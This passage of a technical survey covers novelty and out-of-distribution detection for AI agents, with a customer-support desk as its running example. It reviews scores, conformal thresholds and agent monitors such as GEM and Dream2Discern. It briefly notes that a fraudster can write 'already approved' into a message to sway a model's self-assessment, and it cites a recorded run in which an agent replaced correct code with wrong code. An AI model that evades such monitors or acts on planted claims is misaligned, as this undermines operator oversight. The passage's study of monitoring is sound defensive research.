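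Their remedy is to compare a general base model with a version of it fine-tuned (trained further) on familiar text. The score is S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x). On a typical refund request, the base model's loss might be 2.0 per token and the tuned model's 1.0, so log S is −1.0 per token. On an advertising pitch, the losses might be 2.0 and 2.2, which gives +0.2. An order number to which both models assign the same probability adds nothing to log S. With a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, the ratio raised the AUROC on the film reviews from 0.008 to 1.000.

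The ratio did less well when familiar and unfamiliar requests were similar. Its AUROC was 0.917 on CLINC150, a set of virtual assistant requests that covers 150 purposes and includes some out-of-scope requests. The ratio is also based on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are normal language from another domain. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, to which the base model also assigns low likelihood. On these messages, the ratio scored 0.866, while plain likelihood scored 0.960.

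The ratio also performed poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on legal text to try to detect general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD collection. The AUROC was 0.246 when they computed the ratio for the question alone. It rose to 0.908 when they computed the ratio for the model's answer, because the tuned model tended to write nonsense in reply to questions outside its field. A support desk could likewise score the agent's drafted reply, provided it does so before the agent sends anything or calls a tool.

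### Distance from past tasks

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. It usually comes from a model's last layer, either at the final token or averaged over all tokens. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A detector can store the embeddings of past tasks and measure how far a new task's embedding is from them.

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two embeddings a and b. It equals 1 − (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖), so it is 0 when they point the same way. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new task to the closest past task, or to the k-th closest. Using the k-th closest is safer when the log contains unnoticed anomalies, because a single strange task would otherwise make the next one like it look familiar. But with k set to 10, every delivery change will look novel until the log contains about ten of them.

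Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much past tasks vary in each direction. If μ is their mean embedding and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance of a new embedding x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features with means of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both one unit from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1/1 = 1 and 1/0.1 = 10. The first point is ordinary because past tasks often vary that much on the first feature, while the second is unusual because it is ten standard deviations from the mean on the second feature. Some papers, including one by Ren and colleagues, leave out the square root, which changes the scores to 1 and 100 but not their order.

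The formula treats past tasks as a single cluster around one mean, and *Rainproof* (2022) identifies this as the formula's main drawback for text. For example, if refunds cluster around −5 on one feature and account questions around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1, the overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 5.1. A bizarre message at 0 has a distance of 0, while a typical refund has a distance of about 1. A nearest-neighbour score would flag the bizarre message because it is far from both clusters.

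A company with reliable task labels can avoid this problem by fitting a separate mean for each type of task. Fitting a separate covariance matrix for each type takes far more data, because the matrix for an embedding with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A common compromise is to estimate one matrix from all the types together.

A detector can also compare two distances, as the likelihood ratio compares two probabilities. Ren and colleagues took each article's distance from the training data and subtracted its distance from a broad sample of web text. This raised the AUROC for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.828. In their translation tests, though, the method's AUROC on legal texts was 0.389. Those texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which might be why every method failed on them.

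Distance measures did very well in an early study of large models. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested the first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. When the unfamiliar text came from another domain, cosine and Mahalanobis distance both had AUROCs of at least 0.99, even without fine-tuning. A harder test used banking requests from CLINC150, with half of the purposes as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar:

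| AUROC on banking requests | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no fine-tuning | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| 65B, no fine-tuning | 0.956 | 0.951 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| 7B, tuned on 1 example per purpose | 0.905 | 0.500 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| 7B, tuned on 10 examples per purpose | 0.968 | 0.937 | 0.902 | 0.919 |
| 7B, tuned on all examples | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.930 |

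Liu and colleagues concluded that cosine distance was the best detector, but it clearly outperformed Mahalanobis distance only when there were few examples. With one example per purpose, Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance, because a single example has no spread from which to estimate a covariance matrix. The two detectors performed almost equally well with plenty of data.

They attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's embeddings pointing in many directions. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 sentences was 0.47 in LLaMA-7B and 0.999 in RoBERTa, an older and smaller model. Even so, with the 65B model, 20 per cent of unfamiliar banking requests passed at the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones. These models are more than three years old, so the figures are best read as evidence about the methods, not about what a current model's embeddings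 can do.

Perplexity can also beat distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested a small model, Pythia-160M, using its huge and varied training collection as the familiar data. Across five kinds of unfamiliar text, the mean AUROC was 0.776 for perplexity, 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.653 for nearest neighbours. The paper's own method, which pools token representations with learned attention weights instead of a plain average, reached 0.867. A single cloud is a poor fit for such a varied collection, but a support desk's log is much narrower.

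### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of models trained to do the same job but with some difference in training, such as different random starting values. Their predictions should disagree more on inputs that the training data doesn't cover than on inputs it does. If M models give the probabilities p_1 to p_M that a message is a refund request, the novelty score can be the variance of those probabilities, (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)², where p̄ is their average.

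If four models all give 0.5, the variance is zero, which suggests an ambiguous message of a familiar kind. If two models give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.24. You can't distinguish these cases from a single model's confidence.

Ensembles fail when their members all make the same mistake. Four models trained on the same tickets may all have learned that "move" and "address" mean an address change, so they will all give the delivery change the same wrong label. Ensembles also cost several times as much to run as a single model. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies the same principle to guard models.

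A substitute that takes less compute is to sample several answers from one model and measure how much they differ. Semantic entropy, for instance, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. This needs only text, but the samples all come from the same weights, so they won't disagree when the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Asking the model

An operator can also ask the model how sure it is. In a method called P(True), the model answers a question, and the operator then asks it in a second prompt whether that answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". An operator who can see only the model's text, and not its probabilities, can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage instead.

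The answer comes from the same model whose judgement is in doubt. A model that is wrong about how the courier tool works may also be wrong about whether it used the tool correctly. The model also reads the customer's message, so a fraudster can write that the request is routine and already approved. Because the question is about correctness, a high score doesn't mean that the company has seen such a task before.

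### Two newer scores from inside the model

Shaheen and Mendelson, whose gate for an agent's scope came up in the first section, look at how activations change from one layer to the next. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the request through the model and record the activations after each layer.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that layer, to translate the activations into some 16,000 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as terms about company acquisitions.
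3. Average each feature over the tokens, drop features that are active in almost any text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer.
4. For every pair of active features i and j in adjacent layers, estimate from in-scope requests how often j follows i. The formula is p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α)/(N(i) + αD), where C counts the pair, N counts all pairs that start with i, D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero.
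5. Average −log p(j | i) over all pairs and layers to get the novelty score.

Shaheen and Mendelson tested this on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and compared it with the likelihood ratio:

| AUROC | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts vs long film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| One news topic vs the others (mean of four) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
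| Assistant requests, few purposes (SNIPS) | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Assistant requests, 150 purposes (CLINC150) | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

The method clearly won only on news topics. Some of its errors there were reasonable, since the technology articles it scored as most business-like were mostly about earnings and markets. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the weak results on CLINC150 to features too coarse to separate 150 narrow purposes. The 2B model's false-positive rate on this set was 83 per cent at 95 per cent recall. If unfamiliar requests are the positive class, as in the paper's discussion of its errors, the gate would flag 83 per cent of familiar requests to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A support desk with many similar kinds of ticket might have the same problem.

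There is some evidence that the transitions themselves carry information. A simpler version that only checked whether features had appeared in the in-scope data reached a mean AUROC of 0.845 with single features and 0.916 with pairs from adjacent layers. Longer chains did not improve it further.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts OOD scores to detect wrong answers. It treats each next token as a classification over the whole vocabulary. The activation vector lies in the region of the most likely token, and the score estimates its distance from the border with each rival token's region. For the top token a and a rival b, with logits l_a and l_b and output weight vectors w_a and w_b, the distance is about (l_a − l_b)/‖w_a − w_b‖. The method scales this by the size of the activation vector and averages it over the strongest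 rivals and all tokens in the answer. A short distance means that a small change in the activations would have produced a different token.

They tested it on commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA). The AUROC here is the probability that a random wrong answer looks less certain than a random right one:

| Score | Llama-3.2-3B: CSQA, GSM8K, AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CSQA, GSM8K, AQuA |
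|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632, 0.696, 0.729 | 0.619, 0.715, 0.717 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.660, 0.739, 0.660 | 0.499, 0.500, 0.508 |
| P(True) | 0.477, 0.510, 0.394 | 0.680, 0.703, 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy, three samples | 0.606, 0.644, 0.647 | 0.591, 0.668, 0.696 |
| Distance to the border | 0.692, 0.764, 0.762 | 0.725, 0.772, 0.782 |

Distance to the border beat perplexity by 3 to 11 percentage points and added less than one millisecond to a running time of about 32 milliseconds per token. How well the simpler scores worked depended heavily on the model. Maximum softmax probability was useful with Llama and no better than chance with Qwen, while P(True) showed the reverse. An operator that changes models would therefore need to retest its detector.

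Even in the best of these results, a wrong answer looked more certain than a right one in at least a fifth of pairs. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. The method is easy to set up because it needs no reference set from the operator, but it doesn't indicate whether a task is new to the company.

### What a renter can compute

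Many operators rent their model through an API, which lets them send text and receive text back. Some providers also return probabilities for the tokens the model writes, but few give access to its activations or weights.

| Score | What it requires | With a rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, entropy | Probabilities of the possible answers | If the API returns them |
| Energy | Raw logits | Rarely, since probabilities don't reveal the overall level of the logits |
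| Perplexity of the agent's reply | Probability of each token written | If the API returns them |
| Likelihood ratio | Probability of a text under a base and a tuned model | With a separate pair of open models |
| Distance from past tasks | Embeddings | With a separate embedding model |
| Disagreement between samples | Several answers to the same input | Yes, for the price of the extra calls |
| Asking the model | An answer in words, or its probability | Yes, at least in words |
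| Transitions between layers | Activations in every layer and matching sparse autoencoders | No |
| Distance to the border | Last-layer activations and output weights | No |

The separate models can be small. The company could run an open embedding model on its own servers, store an embedding of every past ticket and compare each new message with them. But the score then depends on how the embedding model represents the message. If that model learned mostly from English, it may place all Hungarian messages close together, so after a few Hungarian refund requests, a Hungarian customs form would also score as familiar. The agent, which reads Hungarian well, would have represented the two very differently.

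### Setting the threshold

All of these scores need a threshold, and most operators have many familiar tasks but few unfamiliar ones to help them choose it. They usually hold out some familiar tasks when building the detector, score them, and set the threshold so that it flags only a chosen share, α, of them.

Split-conformal prediction is an exact version of this. With n set-aside tasks and scores s_1 to s_n, a new task with score s has the p-value

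p = (1 + the number of s_i that are at least s)/(n + 1)

and the gate flags it if p ≤ α. For n = 999 and α = 5 per cent, the gate flags a task if at most 49 of the set-aside tasks score as high, which puts the threshold at the 950th score from the bottom. The reasoning is simple. If the new task comes from the same distribution as the set-aside ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the top 50 with a probability of 5 per cent. This works for any of the scores above, however bad. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1 per cent rate requires at least 99 set-aside tasks, and with fewer the gate would never flag anything.

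The guarantee is an average over all the sets of tasks that the company might have set aside. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can be too weak for someone who has only one set. With 999 tasks and a target of 5 per cent, the true false-positive rate will be between about 3.7 and 6.4 per cent for 95 per cent of possible sets. With 99 tasks, the range is about 1.7 to 10 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that one draw of these tasks shifts all later p-values together, so a threshold that gives too many false positives will keep doing so until the company replaces it. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of sets, such as 90 per cent, though the detector may then catch fewer unfamiliar tasks.

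The false-positive rate also holds only for traffic like the set-aside tasks. If the company sets its threshold in June, the rate may be far higher in December, when many more questions are about gifts. The rate is an average over all familiar traffic, so if 1 per cent of that traffic is in Hungarian, a gate could flag every Hungarian message and about 4 per cent of the rest and still meet its 5 per cent target.

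Unfamiliar tasks that go unnoticed among the set-aside tasks usually raise the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 999 are unfamiliar and have the highest scores. They take up 20 of the 50 places above the threshold, so the gate flags only about 3 per cent of familiar tasks. The higher threshold also lets more unfamiliar tasks through. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this pattern in experiments, and notes that false alarms can instead exceed the target if the unnoticed unfamiliar tasks score lower than familiar ones.

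The guarantee does not cover recall. A detector that scored every message at random would meet the 5 per cent target but catch only 5 per cent of unfamiliar tasks. To estimate recall, the company has to collect or invent unfamiliar tasks and run them through the gate, and the result applies only to tasks like those it tested.

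## Novelty detection in agents that act over many steps

The scores in the previous section apply to a single input, such as a customer's message. An agent gets a new input at every step, because each action returns another screen or tool result. Suppose a customer asks the support company to exchange a kettle for a larger one. The agent looks up the order, cancels it and orders the replacement, all of which it has done hundreds of times, then requests a delivery slot from the courier tool. The larger kettle ships from abroad, so the tool returns a customs form that the agent has never seen, which a gate that checks only the customer's message can't detect.

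An agent can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. If it opens the wrong customer's record early on, later screens may show combinations of details that appear in no successful run. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, attributes some failures of robots with learned policies to errors that compound because the robot has to act in situations its earlier errors created.

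The gate therefore has to keep running during the task, but stopping halfway creates its own problems. If the gate escalates the kettle exchange at the start, a person receives an untouched request. If it stops the agent at the customs form, the old order has already been cancelled, the new one has no delivery date, and a person has to work out what the agent has done. The company can reduce these problems by putting reversible steps first. If the agent asked for a delivery slot before cancelling anything, the form would appear while stopping was still harmless.

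### How false alarms add up over a run

A run is sound if the agent would complete it acceptably, and q is the probability that the detector flags a given step of a sound run. If the steps are independent, the chance of no alarm in N steps is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is 1 per cent and the run has 20 steps, this is 18.2 per cent. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run at r, the operator needs q = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/N), which is close to r/N when r is small.

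| Steps in the run | Sound runs with an alarm, at 1% per step | Rate per step that holds the run to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |

The stricter threshold lowers recall. Suppose the scores of familiar steps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar steps score 3 points higher on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, the detector catches 75 per cent of unfamiliar steps. At 0.05 per cent, it catches 39 per cent. If the unfamiliar situation lasts for three steps with independent scores, the detector flags at least one of them in 77 per cent of runs at the stricter threshold, but the agent may have taken two more actions by then. The split-conformal method also needs at least 1,999 set-aside steps to support a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent.

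Steps in the same run are rarely independent. If each step has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the share of sound 20-step runs with at least one alarm can be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent. It is 1 per cent if the steps in a run either all trigger alarms or all don't, and 20 per cent if no run ever has more than one alarm. Independent steps would give about 18 per cent, which is close to the maximum. If the agent spends five steps in each application and its novelty score hardly changes there, the 20 steps behave like four independent steps, and the share drops to 3.9 per cent.

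Differences between runs have a similar effect. Suppose one run in ten involves a customer with a very long order history, and the detector flags 10 per cent of the steps in those runs and none elsewhere. It still flags 1 per cent of all steps, but only 8.8 per cent of runs have an alarm. Correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer runs, but the average in all these cases is still 0.2 alarms per run, provided the agent carries on after each one.

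An operator can avoid estimating the correlation by setting aside whole sound runs, recording the highest score in each, and using those maxima in place of single scores in the conformal calculation. A 1 per cent target then requires at least 99 whole runs instead of 99 single inputs. The false-alarm rate is an average over short and long runs, however, so a run of 60 steps will still have more false alarms than a run of five unless the threshold takes length into account.

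### GEM, a detector for agents that operate screens

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, developed a detector for agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers by looking at the screen. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and the user's instruction, and the detector judges whether the pair is familiar:

1. Run every screenshot and instruction in the training data through the agent's encoder to get an embedding e_i.
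2. Average the embeddings to get the centroid μ, and compute each one's distance from it, d_i = ‖e_i − μ‖.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these distances. This is a weighted sum of m bell curves, p(d) = Σ π_j N(d | μ_j, σ_j²), where the weights π_j add up to 1. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra curves, determines m.
4. Draw a band around the centre of each curve, from μ_j − 3σ_j to μ_j + 3σ_j.
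5. Let the agent continue if a new step's distance falls inside any band. Otherwise, stop it and notify the user.

Wu and colleagues use several bands because the distances from the centroid in their training data formed clusters. Suppose one cluster is centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another at 20 with a standard deviation of 1. The bands run from 8.5 to 11.5 and from 17 to 23. The detector flags a step at a distance of 14, which a single cut-off at 23 would accept. But the method reduces the embedding to one number, so it would accept a strange screen that lies 10 units from the centroid in a new direction.

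They trained an agent based on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, on the Android dataset AITZ, which covers more than 70 app scenarios. The familiar samples came from AITZ's own test set, and the unfamiliar ones from eight other datasets. The best of five older scores was the plain distance from the centroid, computed in whichever layer of the model worked best. Its AUROC was 0.76 on phones and 0.90 on computers and browsers. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar samples, it also accepted 49 per cent of the unfamiliar ones on phones, 46 per cent on computers and 32 per cent on browsers. The two scores based on output confidence had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.67.

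| Unfamiliar dataset | Platform | Best older method, accuracy | GEM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | Phone | 78.2% | 99.4% |
| OS-Kairos | Phone | 77.4% | 100% |
| Meta-GUI | Phone | 76.6% | 100% |
| ScreenSpot-Mobile | Phone | 65.5% | 100% |
| Omniact-Desktop | Computer | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| ScreenSpot-Desktop | Computer | 46.5% | 96.9% |
| Omniact-Web | Browser | 86.0% | 100% |
| ScreenSpot-Web | Browser | 74.8% | 100% |

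On average, GEM beat the best older method for each dataset by 23.7 percentage points. It added 0.05 seconds to a step that took 0.77 seconds. Its recall on familiar samples rounds to 100.0 per cent for every dataset, so it flagged at most about 0.05 per cent of them. By the formula above, false alarms would then occur in at most about 1 per cent of 20-step runs, as long as the live screens resembled the test set.

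### What the GEM results depend on

The accuracy figures are less impressive for the two computer datasets. GEM's reported precision and accuracy imply that it let through about 44 per cent of the unfamiliar samples in Omniact-Desktop and 46 per cent in ScreenSpot-Desktop. Accuracy can still be high because familiar samples far outnumber unfamiliar ones. The ScreenSpot-Desktop test had only about seven unfamiliar samples per 100 familiar ones, so a gate that accepted everything would be right 93 per cent of the time.

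The same imbalance makes the older methods look worse than they are. Their thresholds maximise the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, however common each kind of sample is. The best of them scored 46.5 per cent on ScreenSpot-Desktop, far below the accept-everything gate. Comparing precision and recall doesn't help much either, because the reported values are consistent only if some rows of the comparison count familiar samples as positive and others count unfamiliar ones.

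Simple rules could also separate much of this data. The agent learned from Android phones, so checking that the device is an Android phone would reject all the computer and browser samples, including the computer samples that GEM let through. For phones, the obvious rule is to check whether the app appears in the training data. AndroidControl covers 833 apps and AITZ about 70, so most of AndroidControl's apps must be absent from AITZ. This rule would also catch Wu and colleagues' own example of an unfamiliar phone task, which is anything that involves the Amazon app, because AITZ lacks that app.

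The evaluation compared GEM only with the five older scores, not with a rule based on device or app. The perfect results on phones could partly reflect differences in how each research group collected its data, such as screen size, language or the wording of instructions. If GEM flags every sample from a dataset that shares an app with AITZ, some of those flags may be for tasks the agent can do. A better test would hold back a few AITZ apps, train on the rest, and then test on both the held-back apps and new screens from apps the agent already knows. A list of known apps would catch the held-back apps but not the new screens, so the results on the new screens would show what the detector adds.

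Results also depended heavily on the model that supplied the embeddings. Accuracy on phone samples was between 94 and 99.8 per cent with four Qwen models and UI-TARS-7B, another screen-operating agent. It was only 33 per cent with two OS-Atlas models, 30 per cent with a combination of BLIP and BERT, and 29 per cent with LLaVA-1.5. If the detector still accepted nearly all familiar samples, as the other reported figures suggest, it also accepted at least nine in ten unfamiliar phone samples with each of these four. Wu and colleagues explain that LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP capture images too coarsely, and that the OS-Atlas models had already seen most of the phone datasets in training. The detector may therefore have been right to treat the samples as familiar to the OS-Atlas models, even though the test labelled them unfamiliar.

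They also used GEM to decide when the agent should ask for help. On a mixture of AITZ and OS-Kairos, the agent alone chose the right action in 49.4 per cent of steps. When it handed flagged steps to GPT-4o, a much stronger model, the figure rose to 58.8 per cent. But GEM had separated these two datasets perfectly in the earlier test, so the agent probably sent every OS-Kairos step to GPT-4o. They gave no results for GPT-4o on every step, or on a random selection of the same number of steps, so the gain could come mainly from using a stronger model more often.

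Wu and colleagues report in the appendix that, within AITZ, the agent's success rate tended to be higher for samples farther from the centroid, with a slight dip at middle distances. They suggest that distant samples are harder to confuse with others and therefore easier to learn. An operator therefore shouldn't treat distance as a graded estimate of risk. The finding concerns familiar samples, so it doesn't show that the agent does well outside the bands.

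### Whether the warning comes in time

GEM's tests score each screen separately and don't measure whether a flag comes early enough to prevent harm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues measured this in *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024) for an earlier kind of agent, a simulated robot arm trained by trial and error to move a box to a target. In familiar conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. They then introduced five disturbances, such as a heavier box or one that moved by itself, and counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

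They tested three detectors. The first applies a nearest-neighbour score to the current state. The second predicts several future states from the sequence so far, and the third predicts the next state from the current state and action. The last two treat a large prediction error as a sign of novelty. Each detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores on familiar steps.

To find out how much warning was needed, Haider and colleagues replayed each accident from the same starting point and froze the arm earlier and earlier until no accident happened. The results for the third detector, over 100 episodes per disturbance, were:

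| Disturbance | Accidents | Preventable by freezing the arm | Average warning needed, in steps | AUROC per step | Accidents flagged in time | Accident-free episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
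| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

The detector distinguished steps with a moving box from ordinary ones very well, yet it flagged only 29 per cent of the accidents in time. Even a perfect detector couldn't have exceeded 40 per cent, because freezing the arm would have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents. The three detectors had an average per-step AUROC of about 0.9. They flagged 52 to 65 per cent of accidents in time, but also 81 to 85 per cent of disturbed episodes that had no accident.

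Some of those extra flags were useful. With the bigger box, the arm failed at its task in 86 episodes but had an accident in only 52, so at least 34 of the 48 accident-free episodes ended in failure. Still, Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific" as a safety measure. Their results don't show that adding a detector makes an agent safe. How much harm a detector prevents depends on what happens after it raises a flag.

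The best detector also depended on the disturbance. The nearest-neighbour detector did best when the box started near the table's edge, a change that is visible in a single state. A heavy box looks ordinary until the arm touches it. Only the third detector, which models how the arm and box respond to an action, caught more than a few of the heavy-box accidents in time. The courier tool could cause a similar problem if its booking form looked familiar but the tool handled a foreign address differently after the agent submitted the form.

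These figures come from a small control model that received 25 numbers per step, so they don't indicate how often a detector for a current language-model agent would raise a flag too late. The support company could still use the same method by taking recorded failures, finding the last step at which handing over would have prevented each one, and counting only flags raised before that step.

### Checking a plan before the first action

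In some systems, the detector can examine later steps before the agent acts. Agia describes a robot that uses a language model to propose a sequence of skills, such as picking up, placing, pushing and pulling. A second model predicts the state after each skill, and a learned Q-function estimates the chance that the next skill will succeed from that state. This estimate can be far too high for an input unlike the training data, so a plan may look good because it is unfamiliar.

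The planner therefore computes the estimate with an ensemble of Q-functions and rejects a skill if their variance reaches a threshold, Var(Q_1, …, Q_B) ≥ ε. The threshold is calibrated separately for each skill, so a skill whose estimates usually vary a little can have a more lenient threshold than one whose estimates normally agree. The planner runs this check before the robot moves and can consider several candidates, so a false alarm may only make it choose another plan.

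Agia's example of an unfamiliar input is an instruction to place a dish on the table when the robot isn't holding the dish. A fixed rule could catch this just as well. The planner's scene description already includes which object is in the robot's hand, so a rule could require the robot to be holding an object before placing it. Another rule could check a list of objects the robot can lift and reject an instruction to pick up the table.

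The ensemble is more likely to help when no recorded fact gives the answer, for instance when a box lies at an angle or distance that the robot never practised. But the experiments don't show how much it contributes, because all the planners compared used the same rejection step. The support desk could run similar rules on the agent's plan, such as requiring a confirmed delivery slot before the agent cancels an order.

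### Signals that appear only across steps

A run can also go wrong while each step looks familiar. The support agent might ask for a delivery slot, receive none, and ask again 30 times. Agia describes Sentinel, a system that looks for two failures of this kind in robots. Many learned robots plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel measures how much the plans differ where they overlap, because large changes suggest erratic behaviour. Meanwhile, a model that analyses video checks whether the robot is making progress, which catches a robot that consistently does nothing useful.

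Sentinel needs successful runs for calibration but no examples of failure. It detected over 97 per cent of failures in simulated and real tasks, 18 per cent more than either monitor alone. In that evaluation, a successful run counted as correctly passed only if no step raised a warning, which is the standard an operator needs.

With enough labelled runs, an operator can train a detector to predict failure directly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dream2Discern* for groups of language-model agents that work on a task together. After each step, their detector reads the run so far and gives it a failure score. To make the detector more robust, they repeatedly look for small changes to its weights that worsen its predictions, then train it to predict the recorded outcomes despite those changes.

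They calibrate the alarm for whole runs. For each successful run, they rank the score at every step against the scores of other successful runs at the same step, and keep the highest rank. They set a cut-off near the 95th percentile of these highest ranks, which gives a separate score threshold for each step. The target is a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs, but this isn't guaranteed, because the rankings and the cut-off come from the same training runs.

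They tested two sizes of the detector on AFTraj-2K, a collection of mathematics, coding and tool-use runs, and on StepShield, where a failure means an agent broke a rule. In both datasets, about half of the test runs were failures.

| Result | AFTraj-2K, 4B model | AFTraj-2K, 8B model | StepShield, 4B model | StepShield, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs classified correctly | 91.0% | 91.5% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
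| Successful runs flagged when the detector catches 95% of failures | 38.9% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 53.1% |

Papers report the second row as "FPR at 95%", but failures are the positive class here, so the number means the opposite of GEM's. To catch 95 per cent of failures, an operator would have to interrupt between a third and a half of successful runs. Ranking runs by perplexity under a general language model gave AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.58 on the two collections, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the 8B detector. Most of that advantage comes from the labelled outcomes. In a single comparison on AFTraj-2K, the 8B detector reached 0.94 with ordinary training and 0.96 with the weight changes.

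The labels take a lot of work to collect for an agent that rarely fails. Zhang and colleagues had 1,944 training runs with known outcomes for AFTraj-2K. If the support agent fails in 1 per cent of tasks, reviewers have to check about 100 runs to find each failure, so finding even 500 failures would take about 50,000 reviews.

Some warnings came early enough to be useful. In one coding run, an agent that was supposed to test a correct median-finding program replaced it with one that returned the maximum. The detector predicted failure at that step, two steps before the test failed. On StepShield, warnings tended to come later. Judging by the 4B model's combined score for accuracy and speed, failed runs had on average 15 to 35 per cent of their steps left at the first warning, with missed failures counted as zero.

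Zhang and colleagues tested the detector only on recorded runs, so they didn't measure whether acting on a warning would prevent a failure. A side experiment suggests that it sometimes could. They had GPT-5.4-mini change one action in recorded runs and continue from there, and 85.7 per cent of the verified continuations of failed runs succeeded. Some of that success may come from GPT-5.4-mini taking over rather than from the changed action, and they didn't use the detector's warnings to choose which action to change.

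## Whether novelty predicts failure or misbehaviour

Novelty and failure can combine in four ways at the support desk:

| | Handled well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A refund in English for a faulty kettle | A refund 20 days after purchase, because nobody told the agent that the window is now 14 days |
| Novel | A refund in Hungarian | A delivery change for which the courier tool returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that the parcel will come next week |

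A novelty detector separates novel tasks from familiar ones (the rows of this table), but the operator needs to know which tasks the agent will fail (the columns). Flagging novel tasks therefore helps only to the extent that the agent fails on them more often than on familiar ones.

Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 daily tasks are novel, and the agent fails on 10 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would then fail on two novel tasks and about ten familiar ones. A detector that flagged exactly the 20 novel tasks would catch only 17 per cent of the failures, and 18 of its flags would be false alarms. If the agent failed on just 0.1 per cent of familiar tasks, the same detector would catch 67 per cent of the failures.

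If a share π of tasks is novel, and the agent fails on a share f_N of novel tasks and f_F of familiar ones, a perfect novelty detector catches πf_N/(πf_N + (1 − π)f_F) of all failures. This fraction rises as f_F falls, so novelty detection makes most sense for an agent that is very reliable on familiar work.

### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the gap between novelty and error for image classifiers. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. In their view, researchers use novelty as a stand-in for error even though the test images have labels, so they could count the errors directly.

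They also point out that novelty has no clear boundary. As they brightened the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 per cent. We can check which pictures the network got wrong at each step, even though no step clearly marks where they became out-of-distribution.

The main experiment paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained images with small changes designed to fool the network. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios. Knowing which set each image came from made it possible to simulate a detector that never misjudged novelty.

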